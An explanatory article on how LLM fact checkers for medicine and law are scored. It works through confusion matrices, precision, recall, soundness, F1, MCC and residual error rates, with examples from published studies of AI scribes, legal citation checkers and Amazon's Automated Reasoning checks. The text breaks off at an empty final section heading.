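# Precision and recall in LLM fact checking for medicine and law

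## What an automated fact checker does and how it is scored

An automated fact checker is a program that picks out the verifiable statements in a text and compares each one with a source, such as a clinical guideline, a patient's record or a database of court opinions. Most current checkers use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Often an LLM also wrote the text being checked. LLMs produce fluent prose whether or not it is true, and their false or unsupported statements are called hallucinations.

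Researchers usually score a checker by its precision, the share of its warnings that are right, and its recall, the share of false statements that it warns about. The two scores can differ widely. Several checkers for medicine and law have high precision but moderate recall, which means that most of their warnings are right but they miss many false statements.

### From text to verdict

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) divides the work into three stages: claim extraction, evidence retrieval, and a verdict with a justification. A short medical answer, invented for illustration, shows how they fit together:

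"Trastuzumab is a treatment for HER2-positive breast cancer. After surgery, patients usually receive it for five years, and doctors check heart function before the first dose."

Extraction splits these two sentences into three claims, each a statement that a reader can check on its own. In the second sentence, the claim about trastuzumab is wrong, because guidelines recommend one year of it after surgery, but the claim about heart function is correct. A single verdict on the whole sentence would not show which part is wrong.

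The checker then retrieves evidence for each claim and judges the claim against it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker of this kind for cancer care. Its sources are oncology guidelines, split into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each claim, the program retrieves the seven passages closest to it in meaning, and an LLM uses them to label the claim TRUE or FALSE. The program rewrites a FALSE claim and checks it again, for at most three rounds, then works the corrections into the answer. It also treats the user's question as a source, so that a detail about the patient isn't labeled FALSE merely because no guideline mentions it.

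In law the source is usually a court opinion, and a single sentence can make several claims about it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from a real filing. An attorney wrote that the Pennsylvania Superior Court, in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, had required plaintiffs to show the precise defamatory content and origin of a statement, and cited 916 A.2d 1123, pages 1128–29. A checker has to establish that a case exists at that volume and page, that it has that name, that the cited pages are the right ones, and that the court held what the attorney wrote. The case exists, so a checker that only looks up citations would pass the sentence, even though the opinion contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words.

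Liu and colleagues' own checker is an agent, meaning an LLM that chooses its next step. It extracts each citation, quotation and holding, searches legal databases and the web, and records which items are correct, hallucinated or still pending. It has up to 30 steps to check each excerpt.

Many checkers also allow a third verdict for claims the source doesn't address. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of hospital stays with the patient's own record and used the labels Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed. The third verdict is an abstention, meaning that the checker does not judge the claim true or false.

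After the verdict, some checkers rewrite the claim, as Vladika and colleagues' does. Others flag it, attaching a warning and leaving the decision to a person. Any claim the checker neither rewrites nor flags passes, and the reader sees it as ordinary text. A false claim can be missed at any stage, for instance because extraction skipped it or retrieval returned the wrong passage.

### Where checkers are in use

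In medicine, one use of automated fact checking is in AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Abridge, which sells one, says in a whitepaper that its system detects and removes hallucinations before the first draft reaches the clinician. This is the company's account of its own product, but the need for some check is well documented. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had a panel of AI models try to refute every suspected error. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one suspected error that the panel failed to refute. Two clinicians, reviewing separate samples, upheld 32 of 33 such findings. The errors clustered in allergies and medication, invented patient identities, and physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultation was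 by telephone.

The 31.3% depends on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues changed the standard of review on a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how common errors are, though it is better evidence of where they occur. Reports from practice describe errors in similar places. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes making mistakes in both drug names and diagnoses. Twenty-seven such products are in use, and none has regulatory status as a medical device.

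Lawyers have a wider choice of tools, some of them very simple. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free service that matches citations against more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the service does not test whether a case supports the point for which a lawyer cites it. Commercial vendors promise more. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* that the legal technology company Filevine has launched a tool for checking briefs and a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a case.

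The best-known count of legal hallucinations is researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, which contained 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). More than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Charlotin credits better AI models for most of the decline and does not think the total is large. But the database includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, and a real case cited for something it never held is much easier to overlook than a case that does not exist.

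A good average score is also of little use in either field, because a single error can matter so much. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) argues that one wrong numeric threshold or drug class in an answer can change a clinical decision. Demir and Canbaz (2026) similarly argue in *When Citations Mislead?* that attributing one legal standard to the wrong case can alter a legal analysis that still reads well.

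### The confusion matrix

To score a checker, researchers need a set of claims they already know to be true or false, usually because experts have labelled them or because the researchers planted the errors themselves. They then sort the claims by whether each one is false and whether the checker flagged it. The resulting two-by-two table is called a confusion matrix.

In an example set of 1,000 claims, 50 are false, so the error prevalence, the share of false claims before any checking, is 5%. The checker flags 25 claims, all of which are false.

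| | Claim is false | Claim is true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 25 (true positives, TP) | 0 (false positives, FP) | 25 |
| Checker passes it | 25 (false negatives, FN) | 950 (true negatives, TN) | 975 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The scoring terms come from medical testing, where "positive" refers to what the test looks for. Here that is a false claim, so a "true positive" is a false claim that the checker correctly flags. A "false positive" is a true claim that it flags by mistake, and a "false negative" is a false claim that it misses.

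Five common scores come out of the four inner cells.

| Score | In words | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flags that fall on false claims | TP / (TP + FP) | 25 / 25 = 100% |
| Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) | Share of false claims that the checker flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 25 / 50 = 50% |
| Specificity | Share of true claims that the checker does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 950 / 950 = 100% |
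| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / all claims | 975 / 1,000 = 97.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 66.7% |

Vladika and colleagues got a result close to this example. On their test set of 60 questions about prostate and breast cancer, whose answers contained 404 claims, they measured a precision of 100%, a recall of 47%, a specificity of 100% and an F1 of 64%. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, found 84.4% of the planted legal errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. When they gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Code instead, precision rose to 76.1% and recall fell to 62.8%.

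The formula for precision does not include missed errors. Three other imaginary checkers, run on the same 1,000 claims, show the consequences and how the other scores behave.

| Checker | Missed errors | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 25 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 97.5% | 66.7% |
| Flags one false claim and nothing else | 49 | 0 | 100% | 2% | 95.1% | 3.9% |
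| Flags nothing | 50 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Flags all 50 false claims and 50 true ones | 0 | 50 | 50% | 100% | 95% | 66.7% |

The second checker has perfect precision but is nearly useless. Accuracy is no better a guide, since a program that flags nothing scores 95%, the same as the one that catches every false claim but raises 50 false alarms. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of the field, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) list accuracy, precision, recall and F1 among the most widely used scores and warn that these scores can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. That warning fully applies to accuracy here, where 950 claims are true and 50 are false.

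It applies much less to a balanced test. Demir and Canbaz built a set of 3,396 legal claims, of which a quarter are supported, half are refuted and a quarter have no basis in the cited opinion. The best models classified up to 97% correctly. That is a strong result because answering "refuted" every time would have scored about 50%, whereas on the 1,000 claims 97% would be barely better than doing nothing. Demir and Canbaz also found that models marked some unsupported claims as supported even when given the full opinion.

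F1 penalises missed errors, but it gives precision and recall equal weight. The first and last checkers in the table both have an F1 of 66.7%, though one misses 25 false claims and the other misses none. A hospital pharmacist and a busy paralegal might well prefer different checkers, but neither could use F1 to choose between these two.

### Factual precision is a different quantity

"Precision" has a second meaning in this literature, and the two are easy to mix up. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to measure how truthful an LLM's writing is. They broke texts into "atomic facts", short statements that carry one piece of information each, and computed

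factual precision = facts that the source supports / all facts in the text,

averaged over the responses in which the model did not decline to answer. Human annotators applied this to biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. ChatGPT, in its version of that time, scored 58.3%. The models are long out of date, but the method of splitting a text and checking the pieces lives on in many later checkers.

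A checker's precision describes its flags, whereas factual precision describes the text being checked. The 1,000 claims have a factual precision of 95% whichever of the four checkers someone runs.

The confusion gets worse when the estimate comes from a checker's own verdicts. Chung and colleagues show a sample report in which their system labels 27 of 30 statements Supported and prints "90% Supported". This figure estimates the summary's factual precision but doesn't measure how often the system's verdicts are right. In the running example, such a report would show 97.5% supported, because the 25 missed errors would count as supported claims. Min and colleagues saw the same bias when they used ChatGPT as the judge, with most of its mistakes being unsupported facts marked as supported.

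An estimate can also be correct by luck, when missed errors and false alarms cancel out. Suppose a checker misses 25 of the 50 false claims and raises 25 false alarms. It would correctly report that 95% of the claims are supported, even though half its flags are wrong and half the false claims go undetected. Min and colleagues' best automated estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores, but they caution that their estimator is still imperfect on individual facts, and a doctor reading one note depends on those individual verdicts.

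"Recall" also has two meanings. Min and colleagues use "factual recall" for how much of the relevant information a text covers. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession. A checker that flagged every false claim would flag nothing in it, since an omission is not a claim. This gap is serious in medicine, where Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of the scribes' notes.

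All these measures give each fact or claim equal weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of Min and colleagues' method, restates this assumption. The scores in the confusion matrix also count each claim once, so missing a wrong drug dose affects a checker's scores as much as missing a wrong admission date.

The checker in the running example has a precision of 100%, and its developer could truthfully advertise that. But a clinic or law firm that bought it would still have 25 false claims among the 975 that passed, a residual error rate of about 2.6%, with nothing to distinguish them from the true ones.

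## Finding out what a published score measures

The running example uses an error-flagging checker, which flags the false claims it finds and lets everything else pass. Some products instead use a claim-approving checker, which approves the claims it can confirm and holds back everything else, usually for a person to review. Its positive class, the kind of claim counted as a hit in the score, is the true or supported claim. Precision is then the share of approvals that are right, and recall is the share of true claims that the checker approves.

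Two checkers with the same precision and recall can therefore produce very different outcomes. Suppose one checker of each type examines the 1,000 claims, 50 of which are false, and both have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

| | Error-flagging checker | Claim-approving checker |
|---|---|---|
| What a recall of 50% means | It flags 25 of the 50 false claims | It approves 475 of the 950 true claims |
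| Claims that go out without review | 975, of which 25 are false | 475, none of them false |
| Claims left for a person to review | 25, all of them false | 525, of which 50 are false |

The error-flagging checker lets 25 false claims through. The claim-approving checker lets none through, but it holds back 525 claims for someone to review, 475 of which are correct. This is a lot of work, but it is safe if someone does the review. If a busy office sends the held-back claims out anyway, all 50 false claims reach the reader, twice as many as with the error-flagging checker.

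A precision or recall figure means little unless the reader knows which class is positive and what happens to claims that don't get a positive verdict. The reader can usually find the positive class in the study, though sometimes only by working it out from the counts. What happens to the other claims depends on how a hospital or firm sets up the product, so a benchmark can't determine it. Two published checkers, one for hospital records and one for company policies, are useful examples because their headline figures are easy to misread.

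### A checker for discharge summaries

Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker for discharge summaries, the documents that describe a patient's hospital stay. An LLM writes the summary, but the checker uses fixed rules. It breaks both the summary and the patient's record into claims with four parts: an entity such as a drug or lab test, an attribute such as "prescribed" or "measured", a value, and a time. For each claim in the summary, the checker finds the claim in the record that is closest in meaning. It then tests whether the numbers match, whether one claim denies what the other asserts, and whether the events happened in the same order. A summary claim is labeled Supported if it passes every test and Not Supported otherwise.

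On 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86. The positive class is supported claims, which is clear from the results section but not from the abstract. The recall is therefore the share of supported claims that the checker approved, though someone who read only the abstract could mistake it for the share of errors caught.

Zeba and colleagues publish enough numbers to rebuild the confusion matrix. They report 2,340 true positives, 288 false positives and a recall of 0.8234. Dividing 2,340 by 0.8234 gives 2,842 supported claims, so the checker held back 502 of them. The other 944 claims were unsupported, and the checker approved 288 of these and caught 656.

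| | Claim is supported | Claim is unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker approves it | 2,340 | 288 | 2,628 |
| Checker holds it back | 502 | 656 | 1,158 |
| Total | 2,842 | 944 | 3,786 |

The reconstruction matches the paper's specificity, since 656 / 944 is 0.695. So the checker marked about 30% of the unsupported claims as supported.

The scores fall considerably if unsupported claims become the positive class. Recall is then 656 / 944, or 69%, and precision is 656 / 1,158, or 57%. For the same checker on the same test, a developer could truthfully advertise either 89% precision and 82% recall or 57% precision and 69% recall, depending on which class it called positive.

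The precision of 0.89 should also be compared with a baseline. Three quarters of the claims were supported before checking, so a program that approved everything would have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be 0.858, slightly above the checker's 0.856. The checker still helps, since 11% of the claims it approves are unsupported, compared with 25% before checking. But it leaves a reviewer with 1,158 held-back claims, 43% of which are supported.

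Zeba and colleagues suggest sending failed claims to experts. They also imagine the checker as a safety layer that flags contradictions before a clinician signs the summary. In that second role its job is to flag errors, so the figures that matter to the clinician are the 57% and the 69%. The clinician would see no warning for the 288 errors the checker approved.

Some of the paper's other numbers are harder to make sense of. When the authors compare their checker with earlier systems, they call its 79.13% an F1 score, but it is the accuracy. They also report results with each test removed in turn. A claim must pass every test to be approved, so removing one can only add approvals and cannot lower the recall of supported claims. Yet the reported recall drops from 0.82 to 0.66 without the numerical test. Recall of unsupported claims could fall, but it should have started from 0.69. Two clinicians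 also judged 97 of the 104 summaries to be clinically consistent with the record, which is hard to reconcile with a quarter of the claims being unsupported. The confusion matrix is internally consistent, but these discrepancies are a reason to treat the exact figures with some caution.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a document of rules that a company uploads, such as a refund policy or a staff handbook. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes and tests the method. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues released an earlier version of the paper in November 2025.

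The tool first uses LLMs to translate the document into logical rules, which the company's experts can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, several LLMs separately translate the question and answer into the same notation. If the translations agree closely enough, a solver (a program that works out what follows from logical statements) tests the answer against the rules.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a handbook under which full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. An employee writes that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. This follows from the rule, so the verdict is Valid. Had the employee not mentioned working full-time, the reply could be right or wrong, and the verdict would be Satisfiable. Other verdicts cover answers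 that contradict the rules, contradictory premises, and text that the LLMs cannot translate or translate inconsistently. The solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation depends on LLMs and can be wrong.

For their main test, An and colleagues took an existing set of questions about policy documents and altered some of the answers, for instance by deleting a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. This gave them 377 valid answers and 186 that were not valid. They ran each answer through the tool three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The results below are for the strictest setting, where all three translating LLMs must agree.

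| | Answer is valid | Answer is not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool approves it | 169 | 10 | 179 |
| Tool does not approve it | 962 | 548 | 1,510 |
| Total | 1,131 | 558 | 1,689 |

"Not valid" is broader than "false" here. Nearly a third of the 186 altered or unanswerable items were answers that merely lacked a condition.

The headline result in the paper is a soundness of more than 99%. An and colleagues define it as

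soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions,

which here is 1 − 10 / 1,689, or 99.4%. The other scores come from the same four cells. Precision is 169 / 179, or 94.4%, and recall is 169 / 1,131, or 14.9%. The tool approved about one valid answer in seven.

Because soundness divides by all decisions, a tool that approves nothing scores 100%. The authors acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 1% of its answers were wrong, approving them all without checking would give a soundness of 99%. In this test, a third of the answers were not valid, so approving everything would give 67%, and 99.4% is a real achievement. The same score would be much less impressive on a company's live traffic, where wrong answers are likely to be rarer.

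A customer who has just received an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, which soundness does not measure. Ten of the 179 approvals were wrong, about one in 18. The soundness score implies only 0.6% wrong approvals, but that figure is low mainly because the tool approved so few answers.

The product's marketing is harder to interpret. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the tool's general availability in August 2025 but did not define the percentage in its title. A companion notice, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". Taken literally, that phrase describes recall, which was 14.9% in the paper. Accuracy in the usual sense was about 42%, lower than the 67% that approving everything would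 have scored. Soundness is the measure in the paper closest to the advertised figure. Both announcements came three months before the first version of the paper, so AWS may have been referring to another test, but a buyer cannot tell from either page.

An and colleagues give sensible reasons for the design itself. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and mostly want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. Soundness measures that likelihood, whereas precision describes only the answers the tool has approved. An and colleagues also consider a wrong approval much worse than a wrong refusal, because the system can revise a refused answer or pass the conversation to a human agent, so they see low recall as leading to more deferrals rather than more failures.

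In tests of the revision step, an LLM rewrote refused answers using the tool's explanations. On policies from six businesses, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. On the main test set, it rose less, from 10.5% to 23.6% in ten rounds. The tool itself judged the revised answers in both cases, so these figures measure how often answers passed its check and are weaker evidence that the answers were right.

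Correcting the translated policy by hand also helped. Experts spent several hours correcting an airline's refund policy, which raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The test was small, with only 18 answers that were not valid, and the experts had used some of the test cases while making their corrections.

How safe the tool's low recall is depends on the software around it. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the tool reports its findings but never blocks an answer, so the developer decides what to do with them. AWS recommends showing Valid answers and withholding Invalid ones, and one of its suggestions for Satisfiable answers is to show them with a caveat. A developer who blocks only Invalid answers is using the tool to flag errors rather than to approve answers. The 99.4% would then no longer apply,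 because it reflects only wrong approvals, and customers would also see many answers the tool never approved.

Even a Valid verdict covers only what the translated policy can express. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the tool might approve the statement. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, but someone has to read that list to catch the problem.

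Like Amazon, Raza and Milic-Frayling combine an LLM with a solver. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, they report near-perfect precision over a significant part of the cases, which they hope will spare people much manual checking. In such designs, the share of cases that get a confident verdict matters as much as the precision, because it determines how much manual checking remains.

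An and colleagues ran several other checkers on the same 1,689 decisions, and the comparison shows how much depends on the choice of score.

| Method | Wrong approvals, out of 558 | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's tool, three translations must agree | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42% |
| Amazon's tool, single translation | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50% |
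| LLM as judge, three votes must agree | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 53% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for consistency across several responses | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 84% |

Precision varies by only about five percentage points, although the number of wrong approvals rises almost twelvefold. SelfCheckGPT has the highest accuracy of the methods in the study, but it approved more than a fifth of the answers that were not valid. Amazon's tool refuses six out of seven valid answers. A company with staff to handle those refusals might still prefer it, but one without them would probably find it unusable.

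### Accuracy, F1 and the alternatives

Accuracy is misleading when errors are rare because it is a weighted average, and the weights come from the mix of claims:

accuracy = error prevalence × recall + (1 − error prevalence) × specificity,

with false claims as the positive class. In the running example, 5% of claims are false, so recall gets 5% of the weight and specificity gets 95%. That checker misses half the false claims and raises no false alarms. Its accuracy is 75% on a text where half the claims are false, 97.5% where 5% are false and 99.5% where 1% are false. It is no better at finding errors in the last text than in the first. There are simply fewer errors to miss.

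F1 avoids this particular problem because it leaves out the true negatives. Written in terms of the cells of the confusion matrix,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A false alarm and a missed error each add one to the denominator, however different the harm they do.

Because F1 leaves out one cell, it also depends on which class is treated as positive. The checker in the running example has an F1 of 66.7% when false claims are the positive class. If true claims are the positive class instead, it has 950 true positives, 25 false positives and no false negatives, and its F1 is 98.7%. The F1 of Zeba and colleagues' checker falls from 0.86 to 0.62 when unsupported claims become the positive class. An F1 published without its positive class is close to meaningless when one class is much larger than the other.

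Three other scores each deal with part of the problem. F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

The Fβ score is F1 when β is 1. When misses matter more, β is usually set to 2, which makes a missed error add four times as much to the denominator as a false alarm. When β is 0.5, a false alarm adds four times as much as a missed error.

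Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall and specificity. It gives both classes half the weight, however few false claims there are.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts track the truth, using all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

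For the 1,000 claims, the scores come out as follows.

| Checker | F1, false claims positive | F1, true claims positive | F-beta with β = 2, false claims positive | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 25 errors, no false alarms | 66.7% | 98.7% | 55.6% | 75.0% | 0.70 |
| Misses no errors, 50 false alarms | 66.7% | 97.3% | 83.3% | 97.4% | 0.69 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 97.4% | 0% | 50.0% | undefined |
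| Flags everything | 9.5% | 0% | 20.8% | 50.0% | undefined |

With true claims as the positive class, a checker that flags nothing has a slightly higher F1 than one that finds every error. This problem affects Zeba and colleagues' result. They also report a balanced accuracy of 0.76 and an MCC of 0.49, which are more informative than the F1 in the paper's abstract, since a checker that approved every claim would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.50. Their checker distinguishes supported from unsupported claims, but only moderately well.

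F-beta separates the two checkers that F1 ranks as equal, but β is hard to choose. Setting it to 2 weights a missed error four times as heavily as a false alarm. That ratio is a convention, and nothing about a drug chart or a legal brief justifies it. F-beta also ignores true negatives, so like F1 it depends on which class is treated as positive.

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is the same whichever class is positive, and a checker that flags nothing scores only 50%. But the relative weight it gives to missed errors and false alarms depends on the number of claims in each class, not on harm. With 50 false claims and 950 true ones, a missed error lowers the score as much as 19 false alarms do, because 950 divided by 50 is 19. The score can also be high when most flags are wrong. On those 1,000 claims, a checker with 90% recall and 90% specificity has a balanced accuracy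 of 90%, yet it would raise 95 false alarms and 45 correct flags.

MCC is also the same whichever class is treated as positive, and it drops when either kind of verdict is unreliable. It varies with error prevalence, so MCCs from tests with different mixes of claims are not comparable. It doesn't help much in choosing between the two working checkers in the table, which score 0.70 and 0.69. The one that misses 25 errors scores slightly higher.

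A tool can also get a low score on these measures for working as its designers intended. At its strictest setting, Amazon's tool has a balanced accuracy of about 57% and an MCC of about 0.20. SelfCheckGPT gets 83% and 0.64 on the same answers, but it made 118 wrong approvals, compared with 10 for Amazon's tool. An operator who can tolerate refusals but not wrong approvals would rank Amazon's tool higher.

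A buyer is better off asking for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, which are enough to calculate any of the scores. If those counts aren't available, the buyer can calculate the proportion of each from precision, recall and error prevalence, as long as the study says which class it treats as positive.

### Measures that stand in for correctness

Other published figures measure something that is easier to count than correct verdicts and seems to go along with them. For example, some measure how often answers cite their sources.

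*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 LLMs could support their clinical claims with exact quotations. Each model received sections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, together with 222 invented clinical questions, and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. For each sentence that contained a claim, the researchers checked whether it had a citation, whether the quoted words appeared in the guideline, whether they supported at least part of the sentence, and whether they supported all of it. A program checked the wording, and an LLM judged the support. On a sample of 70 cases, the LLM's judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators, who were also co-authors.

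| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports at least part | Quotation supports everything | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |

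Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation from a guideline for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. A vendor could report the first figure alone and be accurate. These five models quote about equally often, but the share of fully supported claims ranges from 33% to 78%.

The gap usually comes from a detail that is missing from the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation contained the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. A doctor who found most of the recommendation in the quotation might well accept the rest.

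The other 63% of the claims were not necessarily wrong. When a partly supported claim had an uncovered detail, Zhang and colleagues had an LLM search for evidence in the guideline sections that the model had already read. This search found enough evidence to raise the supported share for Claude Opus 5 to 85.1%, so most of the shortfall came from the model's choice of quotations. Explicitly telling the models to support every point also helped most of them, but did not close the gap. Full support shows only that a claim agrees with its source. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a claim can still be clinically wrong, for example because the guideline is out of date, and that a claim without full support can be right.

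The 98.0%, the 37.1% and the 85.1% are all correct, but they measure different things. The 37.1% matters to a doctor who wants to verify an answer from the quotations alone. The 85.1% is closer to how much of the answer the guidelines support. None of the three is the precision or recall of a fact checker, because nobody here tested whether a checker could pick out the unsupported claims.

Scores on medical benchmarks raise a similar problem, because a high score may not mean that a model makes few medical errors. Many of these benchmarks now grade an LLM's answer against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, one of the best known, uses rubrics written by doctors.

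Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether errors lower the score. They had OpenAI's o3 model answer questions from three medical benchmarks and had another LLM insert a single error into each answer and leave the rest alone. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. An LLM graded both versions against the same rubric. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors and medical students, looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

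On all three benchmarks, the answer with the error most often got the same score as the original. Sometimes it scored higher. The researchers reported the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half, so chance would produce 50%. HealthBench had the highest share, at 59.9%. HealthBench Professional, a version with questions from clinicians and far fewer criteria per question, was close to chance.

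Detection varied widely by type of error. On HealthBench, the original scored higher under the rubric in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubric detected worst, although the reviewers agreed in every case they saw that these could change the patient's care. A rubric catches an error when one of its criteria mentions the fact that the error changes, and rubric writers cannot list every dose a model might get wrong. They can more easily anticipate that a model might fail to send someone with chest pain to hospital, and the rubrics were better at catching errors of that kind.

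A rubric score can still be a fair measure of whether an answer covers what the doctors wanted it to cover. As a check for errors, however, it has its own recall problem, which can't be seen from the score. The inserted errors were artificial, so the exact rates may differ for mistakes that models make by themselves. But the rest of each answer was unchanged, so the ties are strong evidence that an answer can score well despite a serious error.

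Farrow and colleagues also tried a fact checker on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. It split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. It picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it caught roughly 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of these flags may have been correct, and the checker's precision is unknown.

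## Calculating how many false claims get through

Someone who relies on a checked text needs to know how many false claims are still in it. For a checker that flags errors, precision, recall and error prevalence are enough to calculate this. The calculation assumes that a person deals correctly with every flag, so the only false claims left are those the checker missed.

### The residual error rate

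Suppose a text has N claims. Call the error prevalence q, the recall r and the precision p. The text contains qN false claims, of which the checker flags qrN and misses q(1 − r)N. Since a share p of all flags fall on false claims, the total number of flags is qrN / p, and the other N − qrN / p claims pass. Dividing the missed errors by the claims that pass gives

residual error rate = q(1 − r) / (1 − qr/p).

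In the running example, q is 5%, r is 50% and p is 100%, so the rate is 0.025 / 0.975, or 2.56%. With q still at 5%, other values of precision and recall give the following results.

| Precision | Recall | Flags per 1,000 claims | Missed errors per 1,000 claims | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25 | 25 | 2.56% |
| 80% | 50% | 31 | 25 | 2.58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 2.63% |
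| 80% | 90% | 56 | 5 | 0.53% |
| 50% | 90% | 90 | 5 | 0.55% |

Precision has little effect on the share of false claims that get through, because it changes only how many true claims pass alongside them. At 80% precision, the checker raises about six false alarms per 1,000 claims, so 969 claims pass instead of 975, and 25 are false in either case. Raising recall from 50% to 90% removes 20 of those 25. If the reviewer corrects the flagged claims and puts them back, the share of false claims in the finished text is q(1 − r), which does not depend on precision. Precision still determines how much time the reviewer spends on false alarms.

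Both medicine and law already use this quantity under other names. In medicine, it is 1 minus the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative test results that are correct. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* gives an example in which 2% of patients who screened negative on a questionnaire for risky drinking were risky drinkers if the prevalence was 10%, and 4% if it was 20%. In litigation, lawyers who use software to sort documents by relevance can run an elusion test, in which people review a sample of the documents the software marked as non-relevant. The share that turn out to be relevant is the elusion rate, according to *Evaluate Classifier* from the software vendor Reveal.

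The residual error rate depends heavily on prevalence. A checker with 50% recall and no false alarms leaves a residual error rate of 0.5% if 1% of claims were false to begin with, and 11% if 20% were. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* describes the same effect in medical tests, where even an insensitive test can have an acceptable negative predictive value when the condition is rare. A low residual error rate may therefore be due more to the accuracy of the original text than to the checker.

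### From claims to documents

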